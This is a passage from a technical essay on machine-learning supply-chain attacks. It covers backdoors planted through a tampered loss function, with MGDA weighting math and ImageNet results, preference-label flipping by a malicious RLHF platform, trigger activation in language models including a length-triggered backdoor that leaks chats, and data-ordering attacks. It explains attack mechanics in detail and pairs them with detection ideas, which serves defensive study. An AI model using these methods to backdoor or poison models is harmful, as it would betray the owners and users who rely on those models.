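The malicious packages described above all stole data, mostly credentials. In December 2024, by contrast, someone released malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular library for detecting objects in images, that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, as TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* describes. None of the reports on these incidents mentions a backdoor in a trained model. Several use the word "backdoor", but they mean a program that lets an attacker back into a computer.

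The attackers had practical reasons to prefer stealing credentials to planting a backdoor. A stolen password is useful at once and can come from any victim, while a backdoor is useful only after the victim has trained and deployed a model and the trigger has reached it. LiteLLM and Agent Framework were also poor places for a backdoor, because people use them mainly to call trained models and build agents, which doesn't involve computing a training loss.

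The other two packages were much closer to model training. The fake torchtriton package imitated Triton, which compiles code that PyTorch runs on GPUs, and people use Ultralytics to train their own detection models. Whoever controlled those packages had roughly the access that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give their blind attacker, or more, and apparently used it for theft and cryptocurrency mining. These incidents make the level of access assumed in the research literature look realistic, but they don't show how often anyone wants to use that access against a model.

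The lack of reported model backdoors is not strong evidence that none exist. McMahon found the March attack because his machine crashed. The stealers also ran code whenever Python started and sent data to unfamiliar addresses, which security companies can look for in a new release. A trojan in the loss code doesn't need to do either, so a scan for password theft would probably miss it.

A stolen GitHub token with write access may also let a thief change a team's training program later, and a stolen Hugging Face token with similar rights may let the thief replace a published model. Changing passwords after the theft would not reveal tampering that had already happened, so owners would also need to compare their code and models with copies from before the theft.

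## Planting a backdoor through the loss computation

The malicious releases of LiteLLM and Agent Framework ran extra programs alongside the installed software. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack instead changes only the function that computes the loss. The optimizer lowers whatever number that function returns, regardless of what the number measures.

### The altered loss, step by step

For each batch, the altered loss function takes five steps:

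1. It computes the ordinary loss, L(θ(x), y), exactly as the honest code would.
2. It makes a triggered copy x\* of each input, using a short routine that the attacker wrote. For a pixel trigger, the routine overwrites a few pixels. A second routine supplies the attacker's label y\*, which in the simplest case is the same class for every image.
3. It runs the triggered copies through the same model and computes a second loss, L(θ(x\*), y\*), which measures how far the model is from obeying the trigger.
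4. It decides how much weight each loss should get.
5. It returns the weighted sum. The framework then works out the gradient of that sum, and the optimizer updates the model as usual.

With α₀ and α₁ for the weights, the returned number is

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0 \, L(\theta(x), y) + \alpha_1 \, L(\theta(x^*), y^*), \qquad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1$$

The published formula also has an optional third term, which trains the model to evade particular detectors.

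Suppose the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired label. For a photograph of a dog, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, so the ordinary loss is 0.22. The attacker wants every triggered image to be classified as "hen". On the triggered copy, the model gives "hen" a probability of 0.001, so the second loss is 6.91. With equal weights, the function returns the average, 3.57. The optimizer can greatly reduce that number by making the model output "hen" when the trigger is present, and the ordinary loss rises very little as long as the model still outputs "dog" when the trigger is absent.

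In the same example, recomputing the loss for that batch from the model's outputs and the true labels would reveal the attack, because the result is 0.22 while the training code reports 3.57. The gap is widest when the attack first switches on and shrinks as the model learns the backdoor and the second loss falls. Li and colleagues write that the attack would go unnoticed in unit tests (small automated checks of single functions) because the malicious loss is meant to preserve normal training. That is true of tests that check only the shape of the loss, but a test that compared the loss for a fixed batch with a known value would fail if the malicious part was active during the test.

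### Why a blind attacker can't simply fix the weights

The simplest attack would weight the two losses with constants, say 0.9 for the main task and 0.1 for the backdoor, but good constants depend on details of the project that the blind attacker hasn't seen. An untrained classifier that spreads its guesses evenly has a cross-entropy loss of about 6.9 with 1,000 classes but only about 0.7 with two, so the same attack code has to work with losses of very different sizes in different projects. The balance also shifts during a single run. When an owner fine-tunes a model (trains an already trained model a little further), the main loss starts low and the backdoor loss starts high.

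The two tasks also conflict because they require different labels for images that may differ by one pixel. A change to the model that helps one task can therefore hurt the other. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that no fixed weighting of the two losses gives the best model for both tasks, and their code computes new loss weights during training.

### Choosing the weights from the gradients

Their method is the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 for problems with several competing goals. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* to train one neural network to do several jobs at once, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are.

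Write g₀ for the gradient of the main loss and g₁ for the gradient of the backdoor loss. MGDA chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1,\ \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0} \; \left\| \alpha_0 g_0 + \alpha_1 g_1 \right\|^2$$

The gradients g₀ and g₁ can be drawn as two arrows from the origin. As the weight shifts from one task to the other, the tip of the combined arrow moves along the straight line between their tips. MGDA picks the point on that line nearest the origin, called d, which gives the shortest combined gradient.

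Because d is the nearest point, moving from d towards either g₀ or g₁ can't reduce the distance to the origin. This means d · (g − d) ≥ 0 for both gradients, which rearranges to d · g ≥ ‖d‖². A small step of size η against d changes each loss by about −η(d · g), so both losses fall by at least about η‖d‖².

The exception is when d has zero length, which happens if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or if one of them is zero. The algorithm then stops at what Sener and Koltun call a Pareto stationary point. The best such points are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other setting of the model does better on one task without doing worse on another, but not all stationary points are optimal.

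With only two tasks, a formula gives the answer directly:

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{(g_1 - g_0) \cdot g_1}{\left\| g_0 - g_1 \right\|^2}, \qquad \alpha_1 = 1 - \alpha_0$$

If α₀ comes out below 0 or above 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1 instead.

#### A worked example

Take a model with just two weights, where the main gradient is (2, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 1). Then g₁ − g₀ is (−2, 1). Its product with g₁ is 1 and its squared length is 5, so α₀ = 0.2 and α₁ = 0.8. The combined gradient is

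$$0.2 \times (2, 0) + 0.8 \times (0, 1) = (0.4,\ 0.8)$$

A step of size 0.01 against the weighted sum of the two gradients lowers the main loss by about 0.01 × (2 × 0.4) = 0.008 and the backdoor loss by about 0.01 × (1 × 0.8) = 0.008. The task with the longer gradient gets the smaller weight, and both losses fall by about the same amount.

Equal weights would also have worked here. They give (1, 0.5), which lowers the main loss by 0.02 and the backdoor loss by 0.005. Fixed weights can fail when the gradients partly oppose each other. For example, if the main gradient is (4, 1) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 1), equal weights give (1.5, 1), and a step of 0.01 lowers the main loss by 0.07 but raises the backdoor loss by 0.005. MGDA again chooses weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which give (0, 1), and both losses fall by 0.01.

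There is no such direct formula for three or more losses. Sener and Koltun start from equal weights, find the task that the current combination serves worst, shift weight towards it using the two-task formula, and repeat until the weights settle. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reused Sener and Koltun's code.

#### What MGDA doesn't guarantee

In the second example, MGDA made only 0.01 of progress on the main task, instead of a possible 0.07, to avoid hurting the backdoor. Avoiding such harm can slow training. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, observes that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods and can end at any point on the Pareto set (all Pareto optimal models), with no control over which one.

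A blind attacker should worry more about that second property, because the Pareto set includes models that do the main task very well but have barely learned the backdoor, and the attacker can't look at the result and try again. The guarantee that both losses fall also applies only to the batch from which the code computed the gradients. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites work from 2022 showing that MGDA can fail to converge when it uses gradients from random batches, which is how nearly everyone trains neural networks. The mathematics therefore makes the attack plausible, but experiments are needed to show that it works.

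### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments of 2020 and 2021 used ImageNet, a standard collection of 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network. The attack code made the model label any image containing the trigger "hen", a class Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked at random.

When trained from scratch with a small pixel pattern as the trigger, the network reached 65.3% accuracy on the main task, the same as without the attack, and 99% on the backdoor task.

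They also attacked fine-tuning, starting from a pretrained ResNet18 with 69.1% accuracy. The trigger was a single pixel in a 224-by-224-pixel image, which is much harder to learn because the model has to change its answer over a tiny difference. In the 2020 version of the paper, one pass through the training data (an epoch) raised backdoor accuracy to 97% and lowered main accuracy to 68.9%. That 0.2-point drop wouldn't stand out, because retraining a network without a backdoor using a different random seed can easily change its accuracy by as much. A trigger designed to work as a physical object in the scene also reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

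A nine-pixel pattern, which is an easier trigger, took far less time to learn. It reached full backdoor accuracy after 1,000 batches, about a tenth of an epoch, without reducing accuracy on the main task. A short fine-tuning job may therefore be long enough to plant a backdoor, even if the user installs the affected library only briefly.

ResNet18's batch normalization layers complicated the attack. These layers keep running averages of the values passing through them, and a batch of triggered images all labelled "hen" shifts those averages and can destabilise training. The attack code had to either mix ordinary images in with the triggered ones or freeze the averages, which raised the time needed from one epoch to four. A blind attacker therefore has to anticipate quirks of the victim's architecture, and code written for a common network might fail on an unusual one.

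### Adaptive against fixed weights

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared ways of weighting the losses when training a model that reads two handwritten digits as a number. One trigger makes the model multiply the digits and another makes it add them, so there are three losses to balance. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Weights | Reading the number (main task) | Multiplying | Adding |
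|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76 | 0.99 | 9.59 |
| Fixed, 0.33 for each loss | 94.48 | 94.03 | 93.13 |
| MGDA | 95.12 | 95.32 | 91.52 |
| MGDA with normalised gradients | 96.04 | 95.47 | 95.17 |

The last row is best in every column. It beats the clean model on the main task by 28 of the 10,000 test images, though this difference is probably noise. "Normalised" means that the code divides each gradient by the current value of its loss before choosing the weights, so that a task with a large loss doesn't get a low weight just because its gradient is long. Without this step, MGDA did worse than fixed weights on addition.

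The comparison supports adaptive weights less strongly than it first appears. The experimenters found the best fixed weights by trial, which a blind attacker couldn't do, but those turned out to be equal weights, which anybody would guess first. With equal weights, a blind attacker's main accuracy would have been about 1.6 points lower than with the adaptive method, and both backdoors would still have worked more than 93% of the time. The paper also claims that MGDA beats fixed weights by at least 3% on the main task when fine-tuning an existing model. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the method's benefits are greatest in full training, where the table shows a gain of only half that size.

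Later work on ordinary multi-task training also supports fixed weights. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding the losses together matches or beats more complicated methods on popular benchmarks, as long as training also uses standard regularization and stabilization techniques. They suggest that many of the complicated methods can be partly interpreted as regularization, which might explain the result. *AHA* (2025), a paper on finding highlights in video, defends fixed weights on similar grounds and adds that they are the norm in large-scale pretraining. None of this work involved backdoors, and the researchers could tune their settings, so it doesn't prove that fixed weights would work equally well for a blind attacker.

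Malicious code may need only a second loss on altered inputs, multiplied by an ordinary constant, rather than an elaborate routine for finding the loss weights. A reviewer therefore has reason to question any loss function that modifies its inputs and runs the model again.

### Time and memory

The extra computation can reveal the attack. A normal training step makes one forward pass and one backward pass to find the gradient. With a main loss and a backdoor loss, a step in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack makes two forward passes and three backward passes. MGDA needs one backward pass per loss to compute separate gradients, and the framework then needs another to differentiate the sum of the losses. A third loss raises the totals to three forward and four backward passes.

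In their measurements, an affected step took two to three times as long as a normal one, or about one and a half times as long if the code skipped MGDA. Peak memory use rose by 40% because each forward pass stores its own computational graph. If the graphics card's memory is already nearly full, this increase could crash the run with an out-of-memory error, which they acknowledge would make the attack more conspicuous.

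The delay can be too small to notice in the total training time, though. One measured attack was active only for the last 1,000 batches of a 90-epoch run with 20,000 batches in each epoch. That is about 0.06% of the training, so even a threefold slowdown would lengthen the run by only about 0.1%. A record of the time and memory used by each step would still show a sudden jump near the end, and an owner could compare it with a record from a trusted version of the code. If the attack ran from start to finish, the whole job would take two to three times as long, which is much harder to miss.

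### From image classifiers to language models

One experiment in the original paper tested the attack on language, making a classifier of film reviews respond to a chosen name. The 2020 version used a system with 112 million weights built on BERT, an early language model, but it froze BERT's weights and trained only the layers on top. The published version used a RoBERTa model with 82 million weights, in a modified copy of the transformers library. Both models sort text into two classes, which is much simpler than writing it.

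Text generation makes it harder to choose the attacker's label. A classifier's y\* can be the single word "hen", but for a model that summarises articles, y\* would have to be an entire summary, different for each article, and the attack code would have to produce it during training. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) avoids this by applying a second task to the model's output. The summary must be accurate, and if the article mentions a certain name, it must also be positive. A measure of sentiment supplies the training signal, so the attacker doesn't need to write any positive summaries. If that measure is itself a neural network, the training job has to load and run it, and an owner could notice the extra model in memory.

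*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes another way for an attacker's code to enter language-model training. The attacker publishes a language model together with the code needed to load it. The victim controls the training scripts, data preparation and framework, but must run the attacker's code to use the model, and the logic hidden in that code runs during ordinary fine-tuning. The attack in the paper aims to steal secrets from the victim's data. The same method could be used to attack the loss, because in the transformers library the model's own code computes it. Checking every line of the training script would therefore leave the loss function unchecked unless the victim also checked the model's files.

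### Compromised preference-training software

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages. One later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), steers the model towards answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it behaved before this stage.

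*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers an attacker who either builds a malicious platform for running this stage or tampers with an open-source one. Such a change could spread widely, since the paper counts over 8 million downloads for TRL, an open-source library for this work.

The reward model learns through a formula for the probability that people prefer answer o to answer o′ when the prompt is c:

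$$\Pr(o \succ o' \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(c, o) - R(c, o'))}}$$

R is the reward model's score. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the answer people chose. Suppose the reward model already scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, and further training widens the gap a little. If the platform swaps the two answers, the probability becomes 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training narrows the gap and then reverses it.

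The platform uses a classifier to find pairs on a topic the attacker targets, and it swaps only those pairs. If a user's data don't touch the topic, the platform doesn't alter them. Entezami and Naseh describe this as label flipping, a form of data poisoning, but the user supplies clean data and the program corrupts them. In the terms used for other trojans, it is code poisoning that changes the labels and leaves the loss formula intact.

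#### What the experiments found

The user in the experiments wants a model that produces less hate speech, and the platform works against that. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 preference pairs from a public dataset. Their classifier found hate speech in about 1,550 of them, a quarter of the total, and the platform swapped the preferred and rejected responses in between 25% and 100% of those. They trained two small reward models on the altered data and tested them on untouched pairs.

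| Share of hate-speech pairs swapped | DistilBERT reward model, accuracy (%) | GPT-2 reward model, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.74 | 66.65 |
| 25% | 63.66 | 65.61 |
| 50% | 62.67 | 66.00 |
| 75% | 59.90 | 63.01 |
| 100% | 59.08 | 63.36 |

Overall accuracy drops only slightly, especially for GPT-2, where swapping half the targeted pairs lowered it by only 0.65 points. A user who checked only that figure might well accept the model. Accuracy on the hate-speech pairs alone would probably fall further, since the platform corrupted those pairs.

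They then used the reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 117, 345 and 762 million weights. Swapping even a quarter of the targeted pairs visibly changed the scores of the finished models' answers, usually lowering them. The pattern varied with size, and the largest model's answers scored closer to zero.

This evidence is only suggestive. The scores came from the clean reward models, which agree with human choices only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Nobody read the answers to see whether they contained more hate speech. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, trained only models with fewer than a billion weights, and didn't search for the best settings.

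The attack also differs from a backdoor in having no trigger. The finished model behaves badly on the topic for everyone, so a user who tests it on that topic has a fair chance of noticing. The user can check more directly by comparing the preference pairs that reach the reward model's training step with the pairs they supplied. This reveals any swapped pair, unless the platform also controls the comparison. Training a second reward model on the same data with trusted software avoids that problem.

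### What remains untested at current scale

None of these experiments trained a language model with even one billion weights, and today's leading models are far larger. Much of the research on the supply chain of large language models has focused on other routes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, devotes its section on component supply chains to adapters, small files of extra weights that people share to customise a model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) plants backdoors in AI agents by poisoning records of agents at work, or by compromising the environment that produces those records. Data poisoning has also been tested across model sizes. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough, however large the model is. There is no comparable result for the loss attack, and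 no good reason to assume that this finding applies to it.

The published attack might be harder to run on large models. MGDA needs a full gradient for each task, and for a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per number, each extra gradient takes 140 gigabytes. Large training jobs also divide the batch among many processors, so a loss function running on one of them normally has access to only its own share of the data. Each copy of the loss function would compute different task weights unless the copies exchanged information, and an owner could notice that traffic. A loss attack with fixed task weights avoids most of these problems, so the open question of how well fixed weights work matters more for large models than for ResNet18.

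It is also unclear whether the backdoor would survive further training. The ImageNet models were tested straight after the attacked training run, while a language model usually goes through several more rounds of training before anyone uses it. According to *The 'Sure' Trap*, behaviour planted by poisoning the pretraining data can survive those later rounds even when only one sample in 10,000 was poisoned. A backdoor planted through the loss might survive just as well, since it also ends up in the weights, but the experiments on image and review classifiers don't show whether it would.

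## How a planted backdoor is activated

An owner can use a backdoored model for months without seeing anything wrong, because the behaviour stays dormant until an input contains the trigger.

### Before and after the trigger

A backdoor planted through the loss relies on the same weights that process every input. Training has made them respond so strongly to the trigger that, when it is present, the rest of the input hardly affects the output. Some other trojans add a separate mechanism to activate the backdoor, either in the network's structure or during compilation.

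Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, studied how a trigger activates a backdoor in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Their trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". They measured the model's attention, which is roughly how much each word contributes to the summary that the last layer uses to classify the review. Adding the trigger didn't change the pattern of attention in a clean model, but in the backdoored model it shifted almost all the attention to the trigger. They suggest this may be how the backdoor works.

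On ordinary reviews, the backdoored model was 93.41% accurate and the clean one 93.46%. With the trigger sentence added, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label 95.97% of the time, compared with 6.21% for the clean model. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes a research tool that makes backdoored models and tests each one separately on clean and triggered data. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can run only the clean test.

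### Why the trigger has to be rare

Karra and colleagues say that a useful trigger must be rare in normal operation and that the attacker should be able to produce it at will. Rarity limits how much the backdoor reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a share p of those inputs contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower accuracy by at most p. A trigger that appears in 2% of inputs could therefore lower accuracy by up to two percentage points, while one that appears in one of every 10,000 could lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

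Ordinary text can set off a backdoor by accident, even when the full trigger is rare. Few reviewers would write the whole sentence that Yang and colleagues used, but parts of it also activate the backdoor. "I have watched this movie with my friends" worked 94.41% of the time, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" worked 92.65%. Reviewers often write such sentences, so ordinary users would soon expose the backdoor. A single strange word avoids accidental activation but looks out of place. Software can find it by deleting each word in turn and checking whether the text becomes much more predictable.

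The limit on accuracy applies only if the attacker's answer is wrong. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out in *Spinning Language Models* (2021) that many tasks have more than one acceptable answer. A summary can be accurate and still flatter a politician, so standard accuracy scores may stay normal even on articles that contain the trigger. Comparing the tone of the model's summaries for pairs of articles that differ only in the politician's name could reveal the bias.

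### Who supplies the trigger

Researchers often classify triggers by their form. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, separates "syntactic" triggers, such as rare words, from "semantic" ones, such as a topic. Classifying triggers by who puts them into the input is more useful for judging which systems are exposed. For language models, *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the company providing the model as the victim when the attacker supplies the trigger. The paper treats users as the victims if they supply the trigger unknowingly, because the altered answers mislead them.

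#### The attacker edits the input

The attacker can change the digital file before the model receives it. The pixel patterns in the ImageNet experiments work this way, but the attacker can also alter the whole image, for instance by flipping or recolouring it. The attacker needs either a service that accepts uploads or access to the images somewhere between the camera and the model. If the owner keeps the original file, running the model on both versions would reveal the difference in output.

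#### The attacker places an object in the scene

A physical trigger is an object in the scene, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the camera. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a toy Android figure as the trigger in one of their ImageNet attacks. During training, their code represented the figure as green and yellow rectangles. They tested the backdoor with photographs taken in a zoo. They report 99% accuracy on the backdoor task, while accuracy on the main task fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a similar result, in which real traffic cones activated a backdoor that researchers had planted using edited images.

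Not every physical object works as a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) collected 3,205 face images of 10 volunteers and tested seven everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. It found such attacks viable, but earrings failed. Vassilev and colleagues list earrings as an example of a physical trigger without mentioning this result. Everyday objects also give the attacker less control, because a stranger wearing the same sunglasses could set off the backdoor.

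#### An innocent user produces the trigger

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a film-review backdoor that works without any action by the attacker after training. They trained the model to label as positive any review that mentions Ed Wood, a director with a reputation as the worst of all time. They used 10,000 training reviews and 5,000 test reviews from the film site IMDb. During training, the attack code replaced a random part of a review with Wood's name and changed the label to positive.

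Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. The model called 98% of reviews containing the name Ed Wood positive, up from 53%. The starting figure is high because a clean model, with only two possible answers, would call many of these reviews positive anyway. One review that the backdoored model misread complained that even Ed Wood could have made a better film. Only a few reviews in the test data mentioned him, so the 98% presumably comes mostly from reviews into which the experimenters had inserted his name.

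Some backdoors activate without the user writing anything in particular. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. Language models keep track of word order, so length affects their internal computation. A model can therefore learn to misbehave once a conversation passes a certain length. It might then use a connected tool to send the conversation to the attacker.

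Wen and colleagues planted this backdoor with poisoned data rather than code, and they describe its activation by an unsuspecting user as a proof of concept. Their trigger is a long conversation, which may be common in use but missing from the owner's tests, so a trigger doesn't have to be rare in use to go unnoticed in testing. Testing the model on conversations of many lengths would address this.

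### Whether the attacker must control the data

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only published attacks that require control of both the training data and the test data. The Ed Wood backdoor required neither, because the attack changed the training code and not the stored dataset, and strangers wrote the reviews that activated the backdoor.

The same document partly corrects the claim about training data by also saying that an attacker can plant a backdoor through source code control. It does not correct the claim about test data. Vassilev and colleagues define testing data control as the ability to add perturbations to inputs once the model is in use, which the attacker never does here.

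Their glossary suggests a possible defence. It defines a backdoor pattern as "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample", and an unedited review contains neither. On that reading, the Ed Wood attack isn't a backdoor and would be closer to subpopulation poisoning, which changes a model's answers for a whole group of similar inputs. The taxonomy lists subpopulation poisoning under targeted poisoning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, however, regard the main work on it, by Jagielski and colleagues, as another example of a backdoor that needs no edited input.

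The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology, but it could mislead a model's owner. A company might decide that its model is safe from backdoors because outsiders can't tamper with its inputs. That would rule out pixel patterns as triggers, but not a name that customers mention on their own.

### What a backdoor can make a model do

The Ed Wood backdoor always gives the same answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built two backdoors whose answers depend on the rest of the input.

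The first backdoor was in the two-digit reader also used to compare ways of weighting the losses. Adding one pixel pattern to an image of 73 makes the model output 10, the sum of the digits, and adding another makes it output 21, their product. With each of these triggers, the model got about 95% of the answers right. A clean model, which reads the number itself, gets about 10% of the sums right by coincidence, because the numbers from 00 to 09 equal the sum of their digits. It gets about 1% of the products right, because only 00 equals the product of its digits.

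This experiment shows that one model can hold two backdoors, and that a payload (what the backdoor makes the model do) can vary with the input. The network may not have learned arithmetic, since there are only 100 possible numbers and it could have learned two extra labels for each. In a system that reads cheques, comparing the recorded amounts with the images would reveal the changes.

The second backdoor was in a model that counts the faces in a photograph. The model has five outputs: 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more. When the attacker turns off one particular pixel, the model should instead identify four chosen people, using one output for each person and the fifth for "none of them". The backdoor reduced counting accuracy from 87.3% to 86.9% and raised accuracy at recognising the four people from 4% to 62%.

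This is the most ambitious of the three payloads because the model switches to a different task, one that invades people's privacy. It is also the least reliable, for several reasons:

- Recognising a particular face is much harder than noticing a name or relabelling a number.
- Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the network and the sampling of its training data for counting faces, not for identifying them.
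- More than 22,000 of the 22,424 training photographs showed none of the four people, so the model had at most a few hundred examples to learn from. The attack code gave these examples extra weight, but that can't replace missing photographs.

The attack also seems less practical than the film-review backdoor. An attacker who can edit a pixel in a photograph can usually see the photograph too, and could run a separate face-recognition program on it. The backdoor would help mainly if the attacker could change the images but see only the published counts. Comparing those counts with the photographs would expose the backdoor, since the model might output a count of three for a picture of one person.

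### The chance that a test set contains the trigger

Suppose a trigger phrase appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary inputs, and the owner tests the model on 10,000 inputs drawn at random. The chance that a single input lacks the phrase is 0.99999, so the chance that at least one of the 10,000 contains it is

$$1 - 0.99999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. The owner would need about 300,000 test inputs for a 95% chance of including the phrase even once.

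Testers may not notice the backdoor even if their test set includes the trigger, because one extra wrong answer in 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other frequencies. Its third column assumes the backdoor always turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Frequency of the trigger | Chance that 10,000 test inputs include it | Expected loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Expected activations per million inputs in use |
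|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 1 |

A trigger that appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs will almost certainly be in the test set, but overall accuracy still won't reveal it. The Ed Wood test set contained the trigger, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, or about five reviews out of 5,000. Checking the misclassified reviews for shared words would be more informative than overall accuracy, provided there are enough of those reviews to show a pattern.

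The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If the trigger is the name of a new product or politician, a test set collected a year earlier may not contain it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study a related problem, in which a language model gives safe answers throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. This would probably work less well for a backdoor, because if none of the test queries contains the trigger, the probabilities may look the same as a clean model's and give no sign of the backdoor to extrapolate from.

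## Tampering with randomness, data order and augmentation

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0, and each training step moves w halfway to the next data point. The dataset contains two points, 1 and 0. If 1 comes first, w moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If 0 comes first, w stays at 0 and then moves to 0.5. Both runs use the same data, loss and optimizer, but the second ends with a weight twice as large.

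An attacker can steer training without changing the loss function or any stored example, by controlling choices that software normally makes at random, such as the order of the data, the details of augmentation and which parts of the network to switch off for a step. Owners rarely check these choices, and any one of them could have occurred by chance.

### Data order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, studied attackers who control the order in which examples reach the model. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches. For two batches, the formula they use for the weights after training is

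$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

Here θ₁ is the starting weights, η is the step size, and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights. H₂ measures how quickly the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Swapping the batches changes only the last term, which is there because the first batch moves the weights before the second batch's gradient is calculated.

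The formula reproduces the opening example exactly if the loss is half the squared distance to the data point and η is 0.5. The gradient is then w minus the point, and H₂ is 1. At w = 0, the gradient is −1 for the point 1 and 0 for the point 0, so the middle term adds 0.5 to w in either order. The last term is 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 if 1 comes first and zero if 0 comes first.

Because this term depends on η², a single swap has little effect when the steps are small. With a step size of 0.01, the two orders in the example differ by only 0.0001. A real training run has thousands of steps, though, so an attacker can push in the same direction many times.

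#### Damaging the model

The malicious code could be in the data loader, the operating system or the storage system. In the black-box version of the attack, the code has no access to the model. It passes the data on normally for the first epoch while training a smaller "surrogate" model on the same examples. It then ranks the examples by the surrogate's loss and supplies them in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest.

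One test trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes. The network normally reached 90.5% accuracy, but changing the order of whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Moving individual examples between batches made the model no better than random guessing in almost every epoch after the attack began. On a dataset of news articles, changing the order of whole batches made almost no difference.

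The attack behind the first result kept reusing the batches it had recorded in the first epoch. In a version with new batches every epoch, changing their order lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10. Reusing the same batches may therefore have caused more of the damage than reordering them did. Moving examples between batches remained destructive even with new batches, probably because sorting by loss produces batches that don't resemble the dataset as a whole.

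A brief attack can also have lasting effects. In one experiment, maliciously ordering the data only during epoch 10 left the model about 3 points less accurate at epoch 100.

#### A backdoor made from clean examples

An owner would notice a model that guesses at random, so a backdoor requires a subtler attack. Shumailov and colleagues' attack works because the optimizer receives only a batch's gradient, and very different batches can have similar gradients.

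The attack code privately makes a batch of triggered images with the attacker's label and calculates its gradient. It then looks for a batch of clean, correctly labelled images with nearly the same gradient:

$$\min_{X} \; \left\| \nabla L(\hat{X}) - \nabla L(X) \right\|$$

X̂ is the triggered batch, and X is a batch made from the real dataset. The code tried 300 random batches each time and trained the model on the closest match. The model learned to respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training data.

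The best results came from a flag-like pattern that affected 30% of the image. When the attacker could see the model, an average of 91% of triggered images received the attacker's label. With only a surrogate model, the best average was 68%, compared with more than 99% for ordinary data poisoning. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal. Success varied widely with the class the attacker chose. A less conspicuous trigger made of nine white lines reached only 34% with access to the model and 18% without it, compared with about 10% by chance.

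The backdoor attack must choose which examples to use as well as their order, so some repeat and others may never appear, although Shumailov and colleagues describe it as a change of order. Counting how often each example reaches the model would reveal this. If an attack changes only the order, the counts stay normal. The owner can still compare the order with the one a trusted copy of the software produces from the same seed, the starting number that determines a random number generator's whole sequence.

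### Augmentation

Augmentation code gives an attacker more freedom because it normally alters examples after they leave storage. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three attacks that use augmentation code.

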